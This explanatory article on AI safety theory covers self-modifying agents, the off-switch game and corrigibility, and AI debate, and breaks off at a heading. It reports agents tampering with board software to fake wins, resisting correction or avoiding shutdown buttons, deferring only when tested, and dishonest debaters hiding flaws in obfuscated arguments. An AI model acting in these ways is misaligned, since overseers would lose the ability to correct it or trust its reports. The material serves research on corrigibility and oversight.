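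An alternative algorithm from Huang and colleagues has a better guarantee for every possible truth. It gives each option an optimistic score, such as the 84th percentile of its possible average reward, and takes the option with the highest score instead of drawing a random sample. Its regret grows like d√T, the best possible rate apart from logarithms, and it keeps this rate with approximate inference if the errors in both directions are limited. But the percentile has to allow for the error, so the designer still needs to know how bad the approximation can be. With the same limit of 1 on D₂, their theorem requires a percentile above the 99th.

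## Agents that can rewrite themselves

An agent's choices in a bandit problem affect what it learns, and if it can also edit its own program, they affect how it will choose in future. Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that a rational agent with this ability would protect its goals. A program that aims to win chess games will win fewer of them if it replaces that aim with another, so its current aim gives it a reason not to make the change.

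In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) turned this argument into a theorem and found cases where the argument fails. At each step of their model, the agent chooses an action and the program that will make its next choice, which can be its current program. Each step brings a utility between 0 and 1, and the agent discounts future utility by a factor γ per step. With γ = 0.9, a unit of utility is worth 0.9 if it comes one step later and 0.81 if two steps later. The maximum total discounted utility is 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ = 0.9.

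### A perfect agent does itself no harm

Everitt and colleagues give the example of a program that plays chess by sending its moves as text, and gets a reward for winning. Because of a bug, it can also send a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. Whether it sends the command depends on how it values the future.

| Agent | Judges the future by | Expects later choices to come from | What it does about the bug |
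|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The utility function it will have then | Either program | Sends the command, because every outcome will then count as perfect |
| Ignorant | Its current utility function | Its current program | Sees no difference, so may send it by accident |
| Realistic | Its current utility function | The program it will have then | Does not send it, because its future self would play badly |

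By the theorem, if a realistic agent starts with an optimal program, every program it later installs also acts optimally by the original utility function. Suppose the current program is optimal and a potential successor would act badly after some possible observation. The current program would do at least as well after every observation, and better after that one. Since the agent gives every observation nonzero probability, the successor has lower expected utility, and an optimal program will not install it. The next program is therefore optimal too, and the same argument applies at each later step.

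The agent may still rewrite itself in harmless ways, for example to make the same choices with less computation. Bill Hibbard had earlier shown only that at least one optimal program does not modify itself. Everitt and colleagues' theorem covers every optimal program, however it breaks ties.

The theorem assumes that the agent always picks the best option and knows exactly which program each action will install. Its utility function must neither reward nor punish rewriting as such, and its observations must not depend on which program it is running. The agent can also make any rewrite at any time. This last assumption makes the theorem stronger, since an agent with fewer options has fewer ways to harm itself.

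Even a perfect realistic agent can act in ways its designers didn't want. The chess program might keep its utility function but tamper with the board software so that it reports wins. If the original goal was wrong, the agent has a reason to resist correction. It may also remove features that its designers added on purpose, such as forced exploration. Forced exploration restored Phan and colleagues' regret guarantee for some approximate learners, but it usually lowers expected utility, so a realistic agent may rewrite itself to stop exploring.

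### A nearly perfect agent may ruin itself

Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, dropped the assumption that the agent always picks the best option. They study ε-optimisers, agents whose choices are always within a small amount ε of the best. If Q(h, a) is the expected discounted utility of taking action a after history h, an ε-optimiser picks an action a with

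Q(h, a) ≥ max Q(h, a′) − ε, over all available actions a′

Choosing a successor is part of the action, so the successor's mistakes count towards ε. But the agent discounts them, so mistakes in the distant future hardly count.

The main bound follows in a few lines. Suppose that the program in charge at step t will lose δ on average, compared with the best program, from that step onwards. Seen from step 1, this loss is worth γ^(t−1) · δ. The agent was within ε of the best at step 1, so γ^(t−1) · δ ≤ ε. It also cannot lose more than the maximum utility, so

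δ ≤ min(ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1 − γ))

If ε is zero, the loss is zero at every step, as in Everitt and colleagues' theorem. For any other ε, the bound grows exponentially until it reaches the maximum.

Tětek and colleagues show with an example that the loss can come close to this bound. An agent earns 1 for each step it works and 0 for each step it does nothing. Let γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01. Version 1 works and installs version 2, which works and installs version 3, and so on up to version 66. Version 67 and all its successors do nothing. Discounted to step 1, the lost utility is 0.9^66 × 10, or about 0.0096, so version 1 is within 0.01 of the best achievable utility.

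| Step | Bound on the loss from then on | Loss in the example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.0096 |
| 10 | 0.026 | 0.025 |
| 30 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| 50 | 1.75 | 1.67 |
| 60 | 5.0 | 4.8 |
| 67 | 10 | 10 |

A more careful agent only delays the collapse. Making ε ten times smaller postpones it by about 22 steps.

An agent that cannot rewrite itself avoids this problem if its program is within ε of the best in every situation. It then loses at most ε from step 67 onwards, as it does from step 1. Tětek and colleagues' theorem about such agents requires only that the program be within ε of the best at the start, which is not enough, because a fixed program could also work for 66 steps and then stop. Version 1 in the example meets the stricter condition. It would still work and be within ε of the best if it were running at step 67, but version 67 has replaced it by then. A nearly perfect agent may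 therefore do better without the ability to rewrite itself, even though that ability does not harm a perfect agent.

### Errors of knowledge do not grow

Tětek and colleagues also studied agents that choose perfectly but have slightly wrong knowledge. These agents' worst-case loss is the same at every step, whether or not they can modify themselves. This follows from Everitt and colleagues' theorem. An agent that chooses perfectly according to a slightly wrong utility function installs only programs that are also optimal by that function, so its error carries over to each new version without growing.

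Suppose again that γ = 0.9, and that the agent's utility function is wrong by at most 0.01 per step. The agent then misjudges the total value of any plan by at most 0.01 × 10 = 0.1. As with any choice based on estimates, the loss is at most twice the largest error, or 0.2. In general, if the utility function is wrong by at most ε per step, the loss is at most 2ε/(1 − γ).

Wrong beliefs can cost more. If the agent's probabilities for the next observation are wrong by at most ε, the bound is

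2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε))

With ε = 0.01, this is about 1.65. It is larger because small errors about each step add up over the future the agent considers. In Tětek and colleagues' example, the agent earns utility only until its first failure. One action is safe and the other has a 2% chance of failure each time, but the agent thinks both have a 1% chance. It may therefore take the risky action every time and lose about 1.5 in utility.

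A wrong discount factor can do the most damage. Suppose the correct factor is 0.99, so that the maximum utility is 100, but the agent uses 0.9. The agent then gives the first seven steps just over half the weight of the whole future, while the correct factor gives them only about 7%. It will therefore choose seven good steps followed by nothing over seven bad steps followed by endless good ones. Tětek and colleagues' bound on the loss is about 87 out of 100, so a loss that does not grow can still be very large from the start.

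These results also differ in what an ε of 0.01 measures. For an error of choice, it is the total over the whole future, while for an error in the utility function, it recurs at every step. With the numbers above, the worst-case loss from errors of choice starts at a twentieth of the loss from a wrong utility function. It exceeds that loss at step 30 and exceeds the loss from wrong beliefs at step 50.

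### How worrying is the bound?

The bound is a worst case, and the theorem does not show that such a collapse is likely. In the example, every version installs a successor one step closer to stopping. An agent that made random errors might sometimes install a better successor. Tětek and colleagues show that random errors in the utility function can still cause a loss of about a quarter of the worst case, or 0.05 with the numbers above. They have no such result for random errors in the agent's choices, and expect those to need a very different analysis.

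The theorem also limits only the average loss. Suppose that the first observation is of a kind that occurs once in a thousand cases, and that the successor does nothing forever after seeing it. This costs 0.001 × 9 = 0.009 on average, so an agent with ε = 0.01 may install that successor. In the rare case, it loses everything from step 2. (Tětek and colleagues' own version has the successor fail after the common observation, which would break the limit of ε.)

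The collapse matters little to someone who discounts as the agent does. At step 1, the plan to stop after 66 steps reduces discounted utility by less than 0.01. This is reassuring if the discount factor reflects something real, such as a 10% chance at each step that the task will end, because the agent then has only about a one-in-a-thousand chance of still being needed at step 67. But designers may have chosen the factor only because planning far ahead takes too much computation, and Tětek and colleagues think this kind of reason is likely. For someone who uses a discount factor of 0.99, the same plan loses more than half of the possible utility.

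If the agent itself used a factor of 0.99, with the same ε, the bound would not reach its maximum until step 918. But planning further ahead is harder, so the agent might not be able to keep ε as small.

Two other assumptions are that the agent can rewrite itself without limit and that nobody corrects it. Limits on rewriting may only slow the process, since an agent might reach almost any design through many small changes. Outside correction would help more. If operators restored version 1 every ten steps, the bound would never rise above about 0.026.

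In this model, an agent that knows it makes errors may still be willing to rewrite itself, because its reasoning about those errors is subject to the same ε. A designer could make the utility function penalise rewriting, a case the theorem's assumptions exclude. Everitt and colleagues point out that some rewrites are useful, and that it may be hard to write a utility function that allows only those.

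### Learning agents and recent experiments

Rewriting can also damage an agent's ability to learn. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) describes a learner that sorts points on a line into two classes using the sign of a polynomial. It raises the polynomial's degree whenever this increases its utility, for example by fitting its data better. A polynomial of degree d can fit any labels on d + 1 points, even random ones. So if the degree keeps up with the number of data points, a perfect fit is no evidence that the learner will classify new points correctly.

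Wang and colleagues prove that a self-modifying agent keeps a standard worst-case guarantee of learning only if the capacity of everything it could turn itself into has a fixed limit. Capacity here is roughly the largest number of points that the available predictors can label in every possible way. The agents in their study rewrite themselves only when they can prove that the change will raise their immediate utility, so such a proof is not enough to preserve the guarantee. This is consistent with the work of Everitt and colleagues, whose realistic agent considers the whole future.

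Their remedy is to accept a rewrite only if it improves results on separate test data by a set margin and keeps the agent's capacity below a cap that depends on the amount of data. The proof assumes that all the data come from one unchanging source. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) draws the further consequence that an agent whose capacity grows without limit may no longer generalise from a limited number of corrections.

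*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of language-model agents that update themselves. One coding agent collected strategies from its own past work over three rounds. It refused 99.4% of harmful requests beforehand and 54.4% afterwards. Models that trained on tasks they had set themselves also became gradually less safe over 200 training steps.

*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that revised their instructions, memory or tools with paired agents that did not. The self-updating agents completed 47% of the test tasks and the others 36%. The self-updating agents also failed safety checks in 316 of 720 tests, while the others failed none. In one case, an agent wrote a tool that removed sensitive details only on request, when it should have removed them by default.

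The contrast in safety failures comes partly from the method, because Das and colleagues searched for tasks on which the self-updating agent failed and its partner did not. Across all the tasks tried during the search, the failure rate was 32% for the self-updating agents and 24% for their partners. This comparison is fairer, though the researchers were still looking for tasks on which the self-updating agents would fail.

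These systems seem closer to Everitt and colleagues' ignorant agent than to an ε-optimiser. They keep changes that helped with one task, apparently without working out how those changes will affect later decisions. The experiments therefore support the general worry about self-modification but do not test the exponential bound. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) finds little evidence so far about systems that revise their own method of improvement and then reuse it. Such systems are the closest real counterpart to a program choosing its successor.

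An agent can also drift from its goal without any rewriting. *Technical Report* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) tested language models that managed a simulated investment fund with a fixed goal, such as maximising profit, while messages pressed them towards another. All four models drifted to some extent. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) found that newer models resisted this pressure almost perfectly when they ran the fund from the start. But when they took over from a weaker model that had already drifted, several continued in the wrong direction. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across the experiments. An agent may therefore inherit errors through the record of past actions even if its program never changes.

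One proposed safeguard, *SAHOO* (2026), measures how far each version has drifted from the initial model, because comparisons with the previous version could miss a slow change. This should help with gradual declines like those Shao and colleagues found. It would not help in Tětek and colleagues' example if it measured only how each version acts in the world. Versions 1 to 66 do the same work and differ only in the successor they install, so an inspector would have to follow the chain of successors to find the one that stops.

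## The off-switch game

An agent that protects its goals will also protect mistaken ones, so its designers need it to accept correction. Researchers call an agent that accepts correction corrigible. In 2015, Nate Soares and colleagues proposed that a corrigible agent should shut down when asked, neither prevent nor provoke the request, build only corrigible successors, and otherwise do its job. These requirements are hard to combine because an agent usually gets less of its job done when it is off.

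In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues proposed removing this conflict by making the agent uncertain about its goal. Their robot's goal is to do what its human user wants, but it does not know exactly what that is. If the user reaches for the off switch, the robot learns something about its goal.

### Why an uncertain robot defers

The robot is considering an action that is worth U to the human. The human knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot moves first. It can act at once, which yields U; switch itself off, which yields 0; or defer, which means announcing the action and letting the human allow it or switch the robot off.

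A rational human allows the action if U is positive and stops it if U is negative, so deferring yields U or 0, whichever is greater. A robot that does not defer must choose between acting and switching off without knowing U, and the best it can expect is the greater of E[U] and 0. Since max(U, 0) is never less than U and never less than 0,

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

Deferring to a rational human is therefore never worse than the alternatives. It is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative, because acting without deferring and switching itself off would then each sometimes be wrong. The same reasoning shows that free information never hurts a rational decision-maker.

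Suppose the action is worth +1 with probability 0.6 and −1 otherwise. Acting yields 0.2 on average, switching off yields 0, and deferring to a rational human yields 0.6. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, deferring yields 0.6(1 − e) − 0.4e = 0.6 − e, so the robot defers if e is below 0.4. If the robot instead assigns probability 0.9 to the action being good, acting yields 0.8 and deferring yields 0.9 − e, so it defers only if e is below 0.1.

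In both cases, the robot defers if the human would make fewer mistakes than it would by acting alone. This is sensible, but it makes the robot less willing to defer as it learns. A human who errs 20% of the time can stop a robot that is 60% sure but not one that is 90% sure. A robot that is certain will act alone if the human's error rate is above zero.

### Human error

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, let the human's reliability depend on whether the action is good. Let p be the probability that it is good, G its average benefit if so, and L its average harm if not. If the human chooses correctly with probability r₁ when the action is good and r₂ when it is bad, deferring yields

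p · r₁ · G − (1 − p)(1 − r₂) · L

(The printed theorem has r₂ in place of 1 − r₂, but the proof uses the right term.) The stakes therefore matter as well as the error rates. Suppose the robot is 90% sure that acting will bring a benefit of 1, but the possible harm is 5 instead of 1. Acting now has an expected value of 0.4, while deferring to a human who errs 20% of the time has an expected value of 0.62, so the robot defers.

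Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also studied a human who errs mostly when little is at stake, and found a similar trade-off between the robot's uncertainty and the human's reliability. They think deference is sometimes undesirable. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch.

Designers could get more deference by making the robot less certain than its evidence warrants. But in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' calculations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and extra uncertainty reduced its usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from.

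Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, object that Wängberg's model treats an irrational human as someone who tries to get the worst outcome. Their human instead has trouble telling apart options of similar value. The robot learns from the human's past choices, then proposes an alternative to the status quo. Suppose it estimates that the alternative is better by d, with a standard deviation of v, and that the human's perception of each option has random noise of size σ. If we count the status quo as 0, acting yields d, and their formula for deferring simplifies to

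d · Φ(d/s) + (v²/s) · φ(d/s), where s = √(v² + 2σ²)

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and φ is its density. The first term is what the robot would get if the human approved just as often but at random. The second is the value of what the human knows, and it grows with the robot's uncertainty. The table uses d = 1 and σ = 1.

| Robot's uncertainty (v) | Value of acting | Value of deferring | Robot's choice |
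|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.76 | Act |
| 1 | 1 | 0.91 | Act |
| 2 | 1 | 1.26 | Defer |

A robot that makes a single best guess about the human's preferences behaves as if v were 0, so it never defers to a human who makes mistakes. Benavoli and colleagues confirmed this in 1,000 simulations, each with a robot that had seen 30 noisy human choices. Robots that tracked their uncertainty sometimes deferred, and the choice among three methods of calculating that uncertainty made little difference. A rough approximation of Bayesian reasoning was good enough here, although each simulation involved only one decision, so errors could not build up.

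Deference also depends on how much asking the human reduces the payoff. If the robot is 90% sure and the human is perfectly rational, deferring is worth only 0.1 more than acting, so the robot will not ask if the interruption reduces the payoff by more than that. Benavoli and colleagues prove that a robot with no uncertainty never defers if asking reduces the payoff at all.

People may also seem unreliable because their options are hard to compare. Someone torn between a job with a higher salary and one with more free time might choose the first today and the second tomorrow. If the robot assumes that the person has a single utility function, it will treat the change as a mistake and be less willing to defer. Benavoli and colleagues therefore argue that robots should be able to represent several competing utilities, and that people should be allowed to say that neither option is better.

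### A robot with the wrong model

The argument for deference assumes that the robot is uncertain about the right things. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, gives an example in which it isn't. A risky action is worth either 2 or −50 to the human, with equal probability, and a safe one is worth 1. The human knows which value is correct and advises the robot. But there is a 10% chance that a programmer has made a sign error, so that the robot thinks the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. The faulty robot is still uncertain, but it prefers the risky action in both cases, so no advice can change its mind. Even with the best advice, the expected value is

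0.5 × 2 + 0.45 × 1 − 0.05 × 50 = −1.05

An off switch does not help if the robot decides whether to obey it, because the faulty robot would decide not to stop. A hard-coded shutdown rule works better because the human can ask for the safe action and switch the robot off if it starts on the risky one. This yields 1 from a working robot and 0 from a faulty one, for an average of 0.9.

However, the faulty robot will avoid the button if it can. A large reward for shutting down would prevent this, but then working robots would shut down too. Another fix, called utility indifference, gives the robot as much reward for shutting down as it expects to get by carrying on. In Carey's version, this works if avoiding the button slightly reduces the robot's reward, but fails if avoiding it slightly increases the reward, for example because the robot can use the button's parts for something else.

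Carey concludes that shutdown should rely on a small module that programmers can verify, and that the rest of the system should have no incentive to remove it. This requires much less of the programmers than building an error-free model of human values. Carey thinks such a system is feasible but does not design one.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with a correct model might still disable its switch if it can learn about U in some other way, then gather that information before deciding whether to act. *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out that deference therefore depends on the robot's sources of information as well as on whether its uncertainty is well calibrated.

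*Human Control* (2023) gives conditions under which a value-learning agent will stop whenever an attentive human would want it to. Among other things, the human must never request an unnecessary shutdown, and the agent must know everything the human has observed. But an agent that knows this much can work out when to stop without being told. An off switch would be most useful when the agent lacks some of the human's information, and the guarantee is weakest in that case.

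### Private information

In the original game, the human knows everything the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption. In their example, a human wants to delete some files. The human knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the robot knows whether the deletion program is a legacy or a modern one. The four combinations are equally likely. Not running the program is worth 0, and running it is worth the following:

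| Operating system | Legacy program | Modern program |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the robot always asks, the human should say yes on version 2.0, where the program is worth 2 on average, and no on version 1.0, where it is worth −1. The average payoff is then 1. If the robot instead runs legacy programs without asking, the human knows that a question means the program is modern, and the average payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75. So even though both players are rational and want the same thing, the robot acts without asking half the time under the best plan.

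If the robot could tell the human which program it had, the human could make the right decision every time, for an average payoff of 2. Garber and colleagues prove that always deferring is optimal if the robot can communicate everything it observes. But a smaller improvement in communication can make the robot defer less. In some games they construct, allowing the robot one more possible message changes it from always deferring to almost never deferring.

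Giving the human more information can also make the robot defer less. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, if the human sees only the first digit, the robot's best policy is always to ask. If the human sees the full number, the robot should ask about one type of program and run the other without asking. The extra information makes this better plan possible, which raises the average payoff from 1 to 4/3.

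So nothing has gone wrong by the players' own standard. The lost deference matters if the payoffs leave out something the human cares about. Garber and colleagues think such omissions are common, but they do not know how often situations like their examples arise in practice.

### Putting deference first

In all these games, the robot defers only when it expects a better result from deferring. A designer could instead make deference a goal in its own right and rank it above everything else. Benavoli and colleagues suggest giving shutdown instructions absolute priority over the task. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) works out a design with five separate objectives.

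| Rank | Objective | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deference | +1 for waiting for approval, −1 for acting alone or switching off |
| 2 | Access to the switch | 0, or down to −1 for changing whether the off switch works |
| 3 | Truthfulness | +1 if every statement is true, −1 otherwise |
| 4 | Low impact | 0, or down to −1 for changing how achievable various other goals are |
| 5 | Task | Between −B and B |

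The agent maximises a weighted sum of these scores, and the ranking is strict because the weights are far enough apart. Suppose B is 1 and the weights are 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1. Waiting instead of acting alone raises the weighted deference score by 14. It lowers the other weighted scores by at most 13 in total, with 8 from truthfulness, 3 from impact and 2 from the task. The agent therefore always waits, no matter how confident it is or how unreliable the human is.

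If an agent's objectives are strictly ranked, it could keep improving on the first and never pursue the others. Nayebi's agent avoids this because it gets the full score for deference by waiting, so it can pursue its other objectives.

The guarantee also approximately holds when the agent makes small errors, at least in a single round. With these weights, acting alone lowers the agent's score by at least 14 − 13 = 1. If its total score is within ε of the best possible, it can act alone with probability at most ε. Similar arguments limit the probability of lying to ε/3 and, if every impact counts in full, the probability of irreversible steps to ε. The total chance of a violation is at most 2.33ε, a bound that shrinks in proportion to the error. Nayebi's ε combines the error in planning with four times the error in the learned scores.

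The required accuracy is harder to achieve than the paper's abstract suggests. The abstract describes the learning error as a mean-squared error, which is an average, but the theorem requires the error to be small in every possible situation. A learned score can be accurate on average and still be badly wrong in a rare emergency. Nayebi regards accurate learning as an ordinary machine-learning problem that remains to be solved, but a sign error like Carey's in the deference score would reverse the agent's top priority.

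The guarantee is much weaker over many rounds. The agent might break a rule now to earn more later, so the proof requires it to care very little about later rounds. Nayebi says a discount factor γ below 1/3 is low enough, but the theorem's conditions imply a stricter limit, because they require the fourth weight to exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times the sum of all the weights (with B = 1). The first three weights are each larger than the fourth, so the sum is more than four times the fourth weight, and γ must be below 1/9. An agent that discounts this heavily can hardly plan ahead. For higher values of γ, Nayebi suggests limiting the size of the rewards but does not show that this is enough.

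The bound on the chance of a violation also grows exponentially with the number of rounds, as the losses of self-modifying agents can. Over T rounds, the bound includes the factor

1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + … + 1/γ^(T−1)

With γ = 0.05, this factor is already 8,421 after four rounds.

Deference does not ensure good results either. If the human approves everything, a perfectly corrigible agent will carry out harmful actions too. Nayebi therefore assumes a vigilant human who stops any action with negative expected value. In a single round, this human benefits on average if the errors are small enough. The version for many rounds allows an error proportional to g − B, where g is the lowest expected task value in any round without a violation. Since g cannot exceed B, the allowed error is never above zero, so this version cannot apply if there is any error.

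The design's main drawback is that the agent defers even when it knows better. If it is 90% sure that an action is good and the human errs 20% of the time, waiting yields an average payoff of 0.7, while acting would yield 0.8. It would also wait for the toddler's approval if the toddler were in charge of the car. In the file-deletion game, always waiting lowers the average payoff from 1.75 to 1 if the agent cannot send messages. Nayebi's agent can send them, and one truthful word about the program would raise the payoff to 2. Someone must also answer all the agent's questions. Carey objects that a different design that always defers defeats the purpose of giving an AI system autonomy.

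### Does approximate deference correct itself?

Paul Christiano has argued, in a passage quoted in *A broad basin of attraction around human values?*, that an agent does not need to be perfectly corrigible from the start. Agents generally prefer to build others that share their own preferences, so if an agent has a distorted version of its overseer's preferences, the distortion will persist or get worse. But a corrigible agent prefers to build agents that share the overseer's preferences. Even if it knows these only approximately, it knows that the overseer would want the approximation to improve. Christiano therefore expects a "broad basin of attraction" around corrigibility, meaning that agents that start close enough to being corrigible will become more so.

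A toy model shows what this claim depends on. Let x measure how far an agent is from being fully corrigible. Suppose that each new version removes a share c − x of this error, because less corrigible agents resist correction more, and also introduces a new error δ:

x_next = x − (c − x) · x + δ

With c = 0.5 and δ = 0.04, an agent that starts below 0.4 ends up at 0.1, while one that starts above 0.4 gets steadily worse. If δ is greater than c²/4, which is 0.0625 here, there is no basin and every agent gets worse. Whether approximate corrigibility is good enough therefore depends on how quickly new errors appear and how well the agent and its overseers can correct them.

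Critics doubt the correction would be reliable. *The limits of corrigibility* argues that, outside a few simple examples, an agent cannot be corrigible in a strong sense without working out what humans value, and that this matters more as its decisions become more powerful and long-term. For example, an agent meant to avoid manipulating its overseer must know which kinds of persuasion the overseer would object to. If it is wrong about that, it may also be wrong about what counts as a correction.

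In 2025, Jeremy Gillen argued in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* that the basin is essentially an abstract description of ordinary engineering, in which people test a design, work out what is wrong and fix it. Corrigibility matters because an agent without it would have an incentive to interfere with this process. On this account, the agent's cooperation only makes correction possible, and the engineers still have to find and understand each fault. A space probe that accepts new software by radio has the same limitation. Its operators can fix almost anything except an update that breaks the receiver.

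*The Veto Variable* is more sympathetic to Christiano. It says that training which rewards deference and penalises attempts to avoid shutdown would plausibly make corrigibility a stable outcome. But such training can reward only the deference its designers can recognise, and an agent that defers only when tested would earn the same reward as one that always defers.

A smaller error than expected may also be enough to put an agent outside the basin. Carey's faulty robot differs from a corrigible one by a single sign in its program, and it has no reason to let anyone correct it.

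## Debate between AI systems

Asking a human for approval is little protection if the human cannot tell a good proposal from a bad one. Suppose an AI system writes a thousand-page contract. The system's overseers may be unable to check all of it, and if they reward whatever looks right, they may train the system to make bad work look good. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed helping the overseers with a second AI system, rewarded for exposing the first one's mistakes.

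In the debate game, two AI systems each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A judge, which may be a person or a weaker AI system, decides which debater gave the most true and useful information. One debater's gain is the other's loss, and the verdicts serve as rewards in training. The proposal depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

Suppose two AI systems debate where a traveller should go on holiday. The first says Alaska and the second says Bali. The first replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge hears nothing about beaches or the weather in February. But if both debaters always make the best available reply, the arguments the judge hears are evidence about all the arguments they did not make. Similarly, a novice cannot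 judge a strong Go player's opening move but can count the score at the end of a game between two strong players.

### Why optimal play is so powerful

Irving and colleagues measure the power of debate by replacing the judge with a fast procedure H, whose running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the length of the question q. On its own, H can answer only fairly easy questions. If a system offers a solution x, H can also settle questions whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check, a class called NP. A critic who can reply with y extends the range further, to questions where the answer is yes exactly when some x survives every possible y. With more rounds, the condition becomes

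∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1

where ∃ means "there is a statement" and ∀ means "for every reply". This is minimax search with the judge's verdict as the final score. If the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the length of the question, optimal debate can settle every question in PSPACE. These are the questions that a computer could answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it took.

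Suppose, for example, that one debater, the prover, claims there are 26 primes up to 100, when there are 25. The rules make it split the total, so it says there are 15 up to 50 and 11 from 51 to 100. The other debater, the critic, knows that the second number is wrong and picks it to debate next. The prover must then split the 11, and because its numbers have to add up, at least one of them is always false. After about seven splits, the debate reaches a single number, such as 91, which the prover has to call prime. The judge finds that 91 = 7 × 13, and the prover loses.

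For primes up to 2^1000, the debate would take about 1,000 splits. The judge would do one addition per split and test one number at the end. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) prove in *Debate is efficient with your time* that the judge doesn't need to read the whole debate. If a circuit of s logic gates can compute the answer, reading log s + 3 bits of the debate is enough, which is about 23 bits for a million gates.

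So although the judge can be very limited, the debaters need a great deal of computing power. To know which half of the prover's count is false, the critic has to count the primes in each half itself. For numbers up to 2^1000, the best method that Irving and colleagues cite takes roughly 2^500 steps. Their theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computation. They acknowledge that real systems can play only approximately well. They hope such play would still be honest, but concede that this hope is "far from a solid argument".

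The experiment in "AI safety via debate" avoided this difficulty by letting both debating programs see the whole image of a handwritten digit, so the honest one always knew the truth. The judge saw only six pixels and had to name the digit. With random pixels, it was right 59.4% of the time. When the honest program and the lying one took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time, provided that the liar had to name its false digit in advance.

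### A flaw that nobody can find

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that when people debated physics problems, a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that it is not prime but does not reveal its factors. Suppose a dishonest prover claims that it is prime. Any number that is not prime has a factor no larger than its square root, so the prover splits the claim into two parts. The first is that there is no factor below some number X, and the second is that there is none between X and the square root. Both debaters know that one part is false, but neither knows which.

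A critic that could always pick the false part would factor RSA-2048, because about 1,024 picks would narrow the search to a single factor. If the critic has to guess, the debate will almost certainly end at a number that is not a factor, so the judge will side with the prover. The critic will therefore lose nearly every time, even if it can do everything the ideal critic can except factor large numbers.

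Barnes and Christiano do not think this example would defeat debate in practice, because judges could learn to distrust that kind of argument. They worry more about a general method for arguing dishonestly that worked on all the physics problems they studied. The dishonest debater supports its answer with a claim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong. It then supports that claim in the same way, and so on. If the answer is wrong, the chance that ten such claims are all true is about one in a thousand, but each looks reasonable.

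The judge cannot reject arguments just for being long, because honest arguments can be long too. Every step the judge checks in an honest argument will be correct, but so will nearly every step in an obfuscated one. A dishonest critic can also claim that a sound argument must contain a mistake somewhere.

Barnes and Christiano conclude that when debaters are limited, we can trust an argument only if random checks would find a flaw whenever its conclusion is false. This is possible if the argument is short, or if it can reach a false conclusion only when many of its steps are false. Later sets of debate rules, called protocols, use both possibilities.

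### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) eliminates splitting. The prover writes out its whole argument, the critic names one step as false, and the judge checks only that step. If the argument has T steps, an honest critic can redo all of them in time proportional to T log T, so it never has to guess where the flaw is. As with bounded optimality, the standard is what limited machines can achieve.

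Under these rules, a prover that called RSA-2048 prime because it had ruled out every factor would have to write out about 2^1024 failed divisions, which is impossible. An honest prover could write out the quick test instead. Honesty is a dominant strategy, meaning that it wins whatever the opponent does, even if the opponent has unlimited computation.

Human judgement complicates this because people disagree. In one of the paper's examples, a prover reviews the research on caffeine and learning and must exclude studies with clear methodological flaws. For each study, the prover states what share of people would call it flawed, such as three quarters. If the critic objects, human raters judge the study, and the prover wins if the share of raters who call it flawed is close enough to the stated figure.

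Small errors of this kind can add up over a long argument. The theorem therefore limits their effect. If no judgement's probability changes by more than some amount, the probability of the conclusion may change by at most K times that amount. The number of human judgements required then grows with K² but not with the length of the argument. Still, with K = 1, the printed protocol requires about 20 million judgements of the disputed step, although the computer-checked version of the proof uses different constants.

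The method covers problems where the prover can write out the complete argument and a person could verify the solution by reading it, which excludes many problems. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that an AI system's own calculation may be short while a version that people could follow is far too long to produce. The debaters then have to split the problem and explore only part of it, which makes obfuscated arguments possible again.

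### Asking the critic for probabilities

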